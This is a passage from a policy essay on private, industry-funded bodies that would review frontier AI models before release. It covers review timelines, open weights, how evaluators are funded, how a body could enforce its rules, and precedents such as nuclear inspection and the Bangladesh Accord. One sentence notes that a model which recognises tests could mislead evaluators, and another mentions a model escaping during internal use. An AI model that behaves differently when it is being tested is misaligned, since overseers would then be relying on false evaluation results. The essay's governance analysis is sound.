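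Under Anthropic's plan, by contrast, it would be a violation if the evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly, and the agency could stop the developer from deploying further models. This protects evaluators from pressure to rush. Anderljung and colleagues attribute the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly to a certification process rushed to keep up with competitors' deliveries. But an evaluator with no deadline could hold up a model indefinitely, and so could a panel member who opposed its release for other reasons.

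For Heron, the foundation starts a six-week clock when Larkfield's file is complete and pauses it whenever Larkfield owes the evaluators an answer. If the evaluators are late, they get one two-week extension, and a few vetted users may have access in the meantime. The panel must then decide on whatever evidence it has and publish its reasons. It may still refuse or postpone, but it has to name the missing evidence. These details illustrate how Khan's suggestion could work.

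The foundation would also need spare capacity. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each submitted a model every three months, there would be 20 reviews a year, or 120 weeks of work at six weeks each. Three teams would have 156 weeks between them, so they could manage that on average. But developers often release models at about the same time, and if four of them applied in the same week, one would wait six weeks for its test to begin.

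### Why open weights need a stricter decision

Larkfield might also want to publish Heron's weights. The filters' score of 99.2% would then be irrelevant, because users could remove the filters. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) warns of this risk and two others: people could train new dangerous abilities into a published model, and the developer could not make them install fixes. The evaluators would have to judge Heron without safeguards, and after retraining it as a determined attacker might.

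Khan points out that a developer cannot observe what people do with their own copies of a model, so the panel's conditions would also become unenforceable and Larkfield could not report incidents reliably.

Suppose the panel believes there is a 5% chance that the tests missed a serious flaw. If Larkfield sold access through an API, it might find and fix the flaw in ten days. If it released the weights and people used downloaded copies for two years, attackers would have 73 times as long to exploit the flaw. A 5% chance that was tolerable for the API could easily be too high for releasing the weights.

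There is a serious case for open release. Seger and colleagues accept that, up to 2023, it had brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI, because it let outsiders examine systems, sped up progress and spread control over the technology. Ball argues that bad outcomes become much more likely if only a narrow group has the best models, since that group will probably be people and institutions that are already powerful. A panel that always refused open weights would help create such a group.

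Refusal also achieves little if people can already download a similar model, as they could when OpenAI was holding back GPT-2. The panel should therefore ask what Heron would add to the models already available. It should compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the models available when the foundation adopted its standard, and not only with the previous release. Otherwise, the panel could accept a series of small increases without noticing the total. If every release made attackers 10% more capable, they would be about 2.6 times as capable after ten releases.

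Seger and colleagues suggest less risky ways to get some of the benefits of openness, including staged release and special access for researchers and auditors. They also expect some models to become safe to publish as defences improve. For Heron, the panel could postpone its decision on the weights for six months while security teams used the API to find and repair flaws. This seems the best choice for a model whose main danger is hacking, though it leaves independent researchers dependent on Larkfield's permission for longer. Six months would help less against biological weapons, because some defences, such as surveillance systems and stockpiles, take years to build.

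### Risks before release

By the time Larkfield applies to release Heron, its own staff may have used the model for weeks to write software and help develop its successor. During that time, Heron could damage Larkfield's systems. Someone could also steal the model's weights, which would have much the same effect as publishing them. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies. A slow release review could increase these risks, because Larkfield would keep using Heron internally while it waited.

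Both companies' plans treat internal use separately from the release decision. OpenAI wants certified outside organisations to periodically assess highly capable internal models. Anthropic would require a public risk report at least every six months, covering any internal model substantially riskier than those on sale. But periodic checks can easily miss a short period of internal use. Mythos Preview spent 42 days inside Anthropic, and a report published every six months would have about a 23% chance of falling within a period that short.

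Permanent observers would notice more because they could examine a model from its first day of internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that includes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like that of an employee. Anthropic has already started working with some voluntarily, but it can end the arrangement as long as it remains voluntary. Embedded evaluators might also grow too sympathetic to the people they work with every day.

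Embedded evaluators could still miss a model that the company hid from them. To rule that out, auditors would have to account for the company's computing power and look for undisclosed training runs. Brundage and colleagues consider this technically difficult and expect auditors at the lower levels to take most claims about computing on trust.

A simpler improvement would be to start the process earlier. Larkfield could be required to notify the foundation as soon as Heron broke into its first practice network, even if Larkfield had no plans to sell the model. Evaluators could then check how well Larkfield secured the weights and monitored Heron's actions before more than a small team used the model. Anthropic's own check on Mythos Preview took 24 hours, so this need not delay research for long. The evaluators would also be familiar with Heron by the time Larkfield applied to release it.

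## Who pays, and how money affects independence

A release review costs money whether or not the model passes. If the foundation did 20 reviews a year at $600,000 each, the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a basic audit, it would spend $12 million on testing alone. If staff, computing and standard-writing brought the total to $30 million, Larkfield would earn enough from Heron to cover it in about two days, so the industry can easily afford a foundation. The harder problem is that any funder can threaten to withdraw its money.

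### Sources of money

Membership dues are the simplest source of funding. If five developers paid equal dues, each would pay $6 million a year, and the foundation would lose a fifth of its budget if one resigned. A levy based on revenue would be fairer to small developers but would make the foundation more dependent on the largest. A company with half of the industry's revenue would pay $15 million a year, and the foundation would lose half its budget if that company left. A levy on computing power has the same weakness and would be harder to verify.

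A law requiring companies to pay can largely remove the threat that they will withdraw funding. In the United States, public companies must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit that oversees their auditors, and face legal action if they don't. The International Accord, the successor to the Bangladesh factory-safety agreement, charges clothing brands on a sliding scale, but only if they choose to sign. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares these and other arrangements as possible models for AI.

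Charging a fee for each review ties a foundation's income to its workload. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, but they cannot take a drug to a rival regulator. A developer that disliked a private foundation could submit fewer models or look for another certifier.

Licence fees for a certification mark create a stronger temptation, because the foundation would earn money only from models it approved. If the fee were 0.1% of Heron's revenue, the foundation would get $2.6 million from Larkfield over 26 weeks if it approved the model, and nothing if it refused. It would be safer to charge developers when they apply, and to charge the same whatever the result.

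Philanthropy and public grants reduce the companies' influence, but these funders can withdraw too. A donor may lose interest, and a government may cut a grant after an election or an unwelcome finding. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its separate research and review committees work independently of the funders.

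A large upfront gift partly protects a foundation's independence. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board still relies on the company for more funding.

### When the assessed company chooses and pays

AI developers mostly choose which outside evaluators to work with, and often pay them. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

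The credit-rating agencies, which Aidan Gomez used as a warning about closed membership, are also the standard example of this conflict. Before 2008, banks that turned mortgages into securities paid the agencies to rate them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency would go to another. The business was very profitable. Companies and banks that needed ratings paid nearly $5 billion for them in 2006, according to Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs*.

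A US Senate subcommittee investigated the agencies and concluded in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that this conflict of interest was a significant cause of the inaccurate ratings. Accurate ratings might have put investors off, slowed the creation of new securities and reduced the agencies' profits. The subcommittee also found that analysts at Moody's and Standard & Poor's had known about the growing risks in the mortgage market.

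There is evidence that payment affected the agencies' ratings, though some would probably have been wrong whoever had paid for them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Deven Sharma, the head of Standard & Poor's, defended the agencies by telling Congress that "virtually no one" had anticipated what happened, according to Risk.net's *Rating agencies "sold their souls"*, but a general failure of foresight would not explain why the two agencies' ratings differed more in those cases.

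### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its assessor. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor every year. Under existing safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

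The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
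- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, the audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, but 59% were above it on repeat visits. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

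The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the overall effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

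Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was slightly above. Plants seem to have cleaned up when an honest report was likely to lead to severe punishment.

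Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests they helped, but the researchers did not randomise the timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A central pool would do little if plants could still shop for an auditor, and random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the work.

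### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for an AI foundation from the Gujarat experiment is that the same assessors can behave very differently when someone else hires, pays and checks them. The experiment also suggests that rotating assessors is a weak safeguard by itself, since assessors under Gujarat's old system were dishonest despite a three-year limit.

Repeat checks could work for AI too. A second team could rerun some of the attack requests that the first team used on Heron. However, the foundation would have to check a larger share of the work than the researchers did in Gujarat. An evaluator that did four reviews a year, each with a 20% chance of a repeat check, would have only a 59% chance of facing any check. If the foundation checked half of all reviews, the chance would rise to 94%.

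A repeat check can catch an evaluator that skipped tests or hid results, but not a danger that neither team looked for. The auditors in Gujarat measured known pollutants with standard equipment. AI evaluators agree much less on what to measure, and a model that recognises tests could produce misleading results for both teams.

Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor has to learn a lot about a client first. The foundation could randomly assign an evaluator to Larkfield for two years and then move it to another developer.

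The money in the experiment came from funds the researchers had raised, not from the plants. The experiment therefore shows that a central pool can be part of a working system, but not that companies would agree to pay into one.

### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a fund that developers would pay into voluntarily. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and they estimate that this would be $10–50 million for each leading company. Five such companies would supply at least $50 million, more than the $30 million the foundation in this example needs. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society.

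Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to convene the founders and provide the initial funding. That would probably be the fastest way to start, but the Forum belongs to the companies, so the companies would be designing a fund meant to be independent of them. They could also stop contributing.

Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory by law and give companies and evaluators no role in governing the fund. Evaluators would bid for work by submitting test plans, and a committee would judge their competence before comparing prices. Larkfield could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

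The fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, not for favourable results. It also would not pay them more for finding more failures, because that would presumably encourage them to exaggerate. Gujarat avoided both problems by paying a bonus for results that agreed with a second measurement. Kalkar and colleagues also want a protected reserve to pay for repeat tests that neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto. Some of the AI evaluation organisations they work for might benefit from such a fund, but the plan is closer to the Gujarat system than a voluntary pool would be.

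A joint foundation could run the fund itself if a committee without company members assigned the evaluators.

### Standards without industry money

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy go further in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* and propose banning industry funding for writing standards. Companies would instead pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that develops AI benchmarks. Every evaluator could use these tools, which would make results easier to compare.

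Writing a standard involves value judgments and is fairly cheap. Twenty staff at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year, which a foundation could cover by spending 4% of a $125 million endowment annually. Meta has already put slightly more than $125 million into the trust for its Oversight Board.

But companies could still influence standards through the tests they fund. If they paid for excellent hacking tests but no discrimination tests, the foundation would find it much easier to write a standard on hacking than one on discrimination. Nguyen and colleagues want protected funding for tests that concern rights such as privacy. The foundation could also reserve part of the companies' money for tests that its civil society members choose.

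Philanthropic money may not be neutral either, because donors may have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support supposedly independent evaluators. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that evaluators have also been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI.

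A donor with AI shares might prefer lenient evaluations, and one worried about catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. Neither possibility shows that any particular finding was wrong, but they suggest that the foundation should publish its donors' investments and limit how much it takes from any one donor.

### Access, computing power and jobs

An evaluator can depend on a company without taking money from it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

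Free computing can be worth a lot. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that hackers who stole one of METR's access keys in March used $600,000 of free credits for public AI models. A small non-profit would struggle to replace support on that scale if a developer withdrew it.

Controlling access gives a developer even more power over evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). There may be good security reasons for this, but it is a form of operational dependence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*,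 objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, aiming to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers therefore knew that evidence was missing but could not judge it themselves.

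Evaluators' careers may be the hardest problem. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. AEF-1 covers whether evaluators work for the assessed company at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left it or hope to join it. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

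AEF-1 prohibits the assessed company from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly prohibit a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a public register of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. But if every frontier developer used the foundation, a ban on joining any of them would shut evaluators out of most of the best-paid jobs in their field. A one-year ban covering only the companies an evaluator had personally assessed would be easier to accept, especially if the foundation paid some compensation.

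Many experts also hold shares in AI companies and often cannot sell them immediately. The foundation could borrow a rule from American heart-disease guidelines, under which panel members with a relevant company tie may join the discussion but not vote on recommendations affected by that tie. Experts with shares could help build tests, while others decide whether a model has passed.

### Whether only industry can pay

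The usual reply to these concerns is that only AI companies have enough money and skill. Nguyen and colleagues partly agree. They think industry can fund and staff most of what is missing but cannot supply a neutral organisation to bring the parties together.

The reply is less convincing about money than about skill. A government or a few large charities could afford $30 million a year, but they could not easily replace the companies' engineers, and they could not provide access to unreleased models. Companies could lend engineers to build shared tools, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, but the foundation would need to train its own evaluators and offer them stable careers.

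Nguyen and colleagues' main safeguard is a multi-year agreement that commits a company to provide both funding and access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either. Under such an agreement, Larkfield would still owe its contribution if it withheld a model, and would still owe access if it stopped paying.

Prepaying dues would not be enough to hold Larkfield to the agreement. If it paid its $6 million annual dues three years in advance, it would risk losing $18 million by leaving, about what Heron earns in 30 hours. The agreement should therefore specify exactly which models evaluators may examine, how soon and for how long, and give the foundation the right to announce that Larkfield has refused access.

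## How a private body gets companies to comply

FINRA can fine brokers because the law requires them to belong to it. A foundation without that legal backing has to rely on its members' contractual promises or on pressure from outsiders. If it announces that an AI company has refused it access, the company loses something only if customers, insurers or investors act on the news.

### What a breach must cost

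Suppose a company gains D by skipping a review. The foundation catches it with probability p, and the company then loses S. A company that cares only about money will comply if its expected loss is at least as large as its gain:

p × S ≥ D

Suppose, as an invented example, that a month's head start is worth $100 million and the foundation catches half of all breaches. S, the loss to a company that is caught, must then be at least $200 million. If S were only $150 million, the expected loss would be $75 million, and a company would profit by skipping the review.

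Here p has to be the probability that a breach is both detected and punished. If the foundation detected 80% of breaches but its board punished only half of those, p would be 0.4 and S would have to rise to $250 million. A board might well hesitate to punish a member, since the foundation would lose the dues of any member it expelled.

The loss needed also varies a great deal between breaches. The table gives invented figures for Larkfield.

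| Breach | Gain (D) | Chance of punishment (p) | Loss needed (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling Heron without the six-week review | $600 million | 95% | About $632 million |
| Giving evaluators a safer version of Heron | $600 million | 20% | $3 billion |
| Reporting an incident a month late | $5 million | 50% | $10 million |

A product launch is public, so the foundation would almost always notice an unreviewed release. A substituted model is much harder to spot. With a 20% chance of detection, deterring substitution would take a $3 billion loss, which no private body could plausibly impose. If better inspection raised that chance to 60%, the loss needed would fall to $1 billion.

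By the same reasoning, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation can deter only violations that earn a company less than that, even if the state catches every one. Companies also comply for reasons the formula leaves out, such as pressure from their own staff, but a foundation would be unwise to depend on those reasons.

### What a foundation can take away

A contract is probably the strongest tool, because a court or an arbitrator (a private judge whom both sides accept) can enforce it. When Larkfield joined, it could promise not to release a covered model before clearance, and to pay a fixed sum if it did. It would be hard to set that sum high enough to deter a breach. American courts often refuse to enforce an agreed payment that looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss, and the foundation would lose little from an early release. An order to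 stop selling Heron might work better, since it would cut off the income that made the breach attractive, but it would not help once Larkfield had published the weights.

The foundation could also own a certification mark and license it to developers that pass. If Larkfield broke the rules, the foundation could withdraw the mark, and sue if Larkfield kept using it. The cost to Larkfield would depend on its buyers. If customers who provide a tenth of Heron's income insisted on the mark, losing it would cost Larkfield $10 million a week. At that rate, cancelling out a $600 million gain would take 60 weeks, but Heron earns money for only 26.

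The foundation can easily publicize a company's breach, which lets others respond to it. A bank's contract could allow it to stop paying for a model that loses its certificate, and an insurer could raise its premiums. Suspending a company takes away the benefits of membership but may also end the foundation's right to inspect it, so suspension works better as a threat than as a punishment.

A stock exchange can make safety checks a condition of listing a company's shares. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has proposed AI safety standards of this kind, which would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). An exchange has to file a proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment,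 as it did with an earlier proposal from the same exchange (SEC, 2019).

Losing a listing can seriously harm a company, because it makes shares harder to sell and money harder to raise. But a company that disliked the rule could list on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange instead, and a privately held developer would not be affected. An annual examination would also come too late to influence most releases.

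### Protection from lawsuits

A government could make certification much more valuable by protecting certified companies from some lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a legislature set up a commission to license private standard-setting bodies. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would certify that the developer met the body's safety and security standards and audit the developer once a year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer in tort (the law of wrongful injury and damage).

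A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The protection would not cover harm from a model that escaped during the developer's internal use, or exempt the developer from duties under civil rights and consumer law. Ball also describes a weaker version, with full protection only for smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. For larger incidents, courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

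Here S is the value of the protection. If Larkfield had a 2% chance each year of losing a $10 billion misuse case, the protection would be worth about $200 million a year. That would be just enough to stop Larkfield from skipping the review in the first example above, but too little if the review cost it $600 million. A developer that expected to win such cases would value the protection much less.

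Ball wants the commission to license several bodies, so that they compete on cost and try out different methods. Developers might then choose the most lenient one, as banks did with credit-rating agencies. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove the protection from every company that body had certified. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid a lax body. Ball admits that revocation is a blunt penalty. It would punish careful companies along with the careless one, so the commission might be reluctant to use it when there are only about five frontier developers.

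Part of the case for limiting liability is Ball's argument that AI will be as fundamental as other basic technologies, such as the telephone. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines. Ball also points out that only about half the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the American compensation programme for vaccine injuries.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, while a telephone company has no similar control over what callers say. The vaccine programme pays people who are injured, but Ball's outline includes no compensation fund, so someone harmed by a certified model might be able to sue only a hacker with no money.

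A joint foundation might not qualify for a licence either. Ball would require private bodies to show that they are independent of industry, and suggests barring people who have recently worked at frontier AI companies from their boards. A foundation that gave developers votes might have to choose between keeping those votes and getting the legal protection that would attract members.

### A chemical industry programme without sanctions

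The American chemical industry tried to improve its conduct without formal penalties. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public distrusted the whole industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. The programme included more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, with no outside check required. The association could expel a member for breaking the rules, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

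King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used emissions reports that American law required from both members and non-members. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and type of production.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme started, members improved no faster than non-members. In some comparisons they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could have cited progress that its programme apparently did little to cause.

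King and Lenox suggest that membership may have acted as a smoke screen, since outsiders could not easily tell a careful member from a careless one. Another explanation they mention is that members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Emissions were also only one part of the programme, which covered other matters such as accident planning.

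The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill, cited a more favourable analysis of the programme. That analysis credited the programme's success to informal pressure from executives of leading companies, who urged others at meetings to follow the codes. Such pressure may well have changed procedures, but the emissions data are better evidence of results.

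By 2002 the industry had added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, cites a federal report that credits the study with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

### Inspection and insurance in nuclear power

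American nuclear operators set up a much tougher system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Fearing that one badly run plant could ruin the whole industry, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Every organisation licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, according to its own chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. The budget works out to about $5 million per member, close to the $6 million in dues assumed earlier for an AI foundation.

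The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how it worked at the time. Teams of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. About a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry and had to come from companies other than the one being inspected. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant.

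Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all the operators in a private room and revealed every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggered a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

The operators' mutual insurer charged lower premiums for plants with top grades. It also required operators to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, so an operator that left INPO would have risked losing its cover.

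INPO also had the backing of a government regulator, the NRC. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where they found employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Today, INPO can suspend an unresponsive member. If it learns of a breach of federal rules that an operator has not reported, it must make sure the NRC finds out.

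Plants became considerably safer over INPO's first 30 years, with far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as not rigorous enough and asked whether industry funding makes INPO less impartial.

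An AI foundation would find parts of this system hard to copy. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so an operator had little to gain by beating its rivals to market. AI chief executives at a similar private meeting would learn about their competitors' weaknesses. INPO also keeps its grades from the public, and its board consists of its own chief executive and those of its members, with outsiders only on an advisory council. Civil society groups would presumably reject both arrangements.

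Insurance looks easier to copy from other industries, but it would only work if AI developers needed it. Nuclear operators have to insure their plants, while a rich AI developer might pay for its own losses.

### A contract between brands and unions

The Bangladesh Accord gave civil society a contract it could enforce. About 200 clothing brands and retailers signed it with global unions after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013. It covered more than 1,600 suppliers, according to Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions. Brands had to require their suppliers to make dangerous buildings safe by fixed deadlines. They also had to negotiate commercial terms that let suppliers afford the repairs, according to IndustriALL, one of the union federations.

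Disputes under the Bangladesh Accord went first to its steering committee. Either side could then appeal to arbitration in The Hague, as The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* describes.

IndustriALL and another union federation, UNI, filed arbitration cases against two brands, the first in July 2016 and the second in October, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). The three arbitrators were in place by February 2017 and ruled in September that they could hear both cases. The brands settled in December 2017 and January 2018, before the hearing, and the cases formally closed in July 2018. The arbitrators kept the brands' names confidential.

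One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to fix dangers in its supply chain, one of the largest such payments any brand had made, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand*. The Independent (Bangladesh)'s *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases closed* (2018) reported that the Bangladesh Accord would divide the money among eligible factories.

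The unions could bring these cases without the brands' consent, and this is the most useful feature for a joint foundation to copy. A board with many company members might never vote to sue one of them. If each civil society group signed the contract itself, it could bring a case even if the board voted against it.

But the sanctions would be far too weak for AI. Heron would earn $2.3 million in about four hours. The first case took two years from filing to closure, enough time for eight new frontier models if one came out every three months. Confidentiality also spared the brands most of the bad publicity. A contract with AI developers would need to let the foundation publicly name the company and let an emergency arbitrator halt a release within days.

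It is also hard to judge from two cases how well the other brands behaved. They may have met their deadlines, or the unions may have lacked the money to bring cases against them.

### Companies that never join

A developer outside the foundation can benefit from its work without following its rules. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, points out that companies get many of an association's collective benefits, such as lobbying, without joining. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats this free riding as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation. In AI, an outsider would gain even more, because it could launch a model while rivals in the foundation waited six weeks for theirs to pass review.

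The foundation may still be able to reach outsiders through their customers. The factory owners in Bangladesh did not have to sign the Accord, because the brands that bought from them had promised to demand repairs. In the same way, banks, hospitals and cloud companies could promise the foundation to use or host only certified models.

The effect would depend on how much of a developer's income came from such buyers. Suppose a developer outside the foundation earns $2 billion a year and would lose $200 million of that to review delays if it joined. If buyers who insist on certification provide 30% of its income, it risks $600 million a year by staying out and should join. If they provide only 5%, it risks $100 million and will probably stay out.

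Some evidence suggests that outside pressure can affect non-members. King and Lenox found that the chemical industry as a whole improved faster after Responsible Care began, although the programme's members did not. One explanation they offer is that the programme drew public attention to the companies that had not joined, but this is speculative.

Foreign developers that want American or European customers would feel the same pressure from buyers. Ball thinks private bodies can work across borders more easily than governments, so a Chinese developer might accept a review by a foundation even if it would refuse one by an American agency. Protection from lawsuits would attract a Chinese developer less, because it is already harder to sue. Ball cites Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue for anyone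 Manus harmed, whether or not Anthropic was most to blame.

Legal protection could appeal more to open-weight developers within reach of American courts. Ball argues that ordinary liability would be harsh on them even if they were careful, because a developer that keeps its weights private can always take stronger precautions. Ball suggests they could have their own private body, with standards suited to models that nobody can monitor after release. That body would need to be strict about what its members published, or it would protect developers from the consequences of their riskiest releases.

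Buyers have less influence over a developer that gives its weights away. If the large cloud companies refused to host an uncertified model, many businesses would stop using it, and the developer might lose some income from support and hosting. A government could add pressure by buying only certified models. These measures would not stop criminals from running their own copies.

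## Antitrust law and the role of government

The pressure that makes companies obey a private foundation can also be illegal. If five developers promise not to sell a model until a panel clears it, and the large cloud companies promise not to host models without a certificate, then competitors and their business partners have together kept a product off the market, which antitrust law exists largely to prevent.

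### Why an agreement to wait can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer may delay its own model for as long as it likes, but agreeing with a rival that both will wait may violate the law, because customers may lose a better or cheaper product that competition would have brought sooner. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and each company in the agreement can be liable for the whole amount.

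Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the more lenient "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. Courts usually apply this rule to product standards because standards can help buyers compare products.

Safety is a weaker defence against antitrust claims than it sounds. In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, ruling that a company cannot justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

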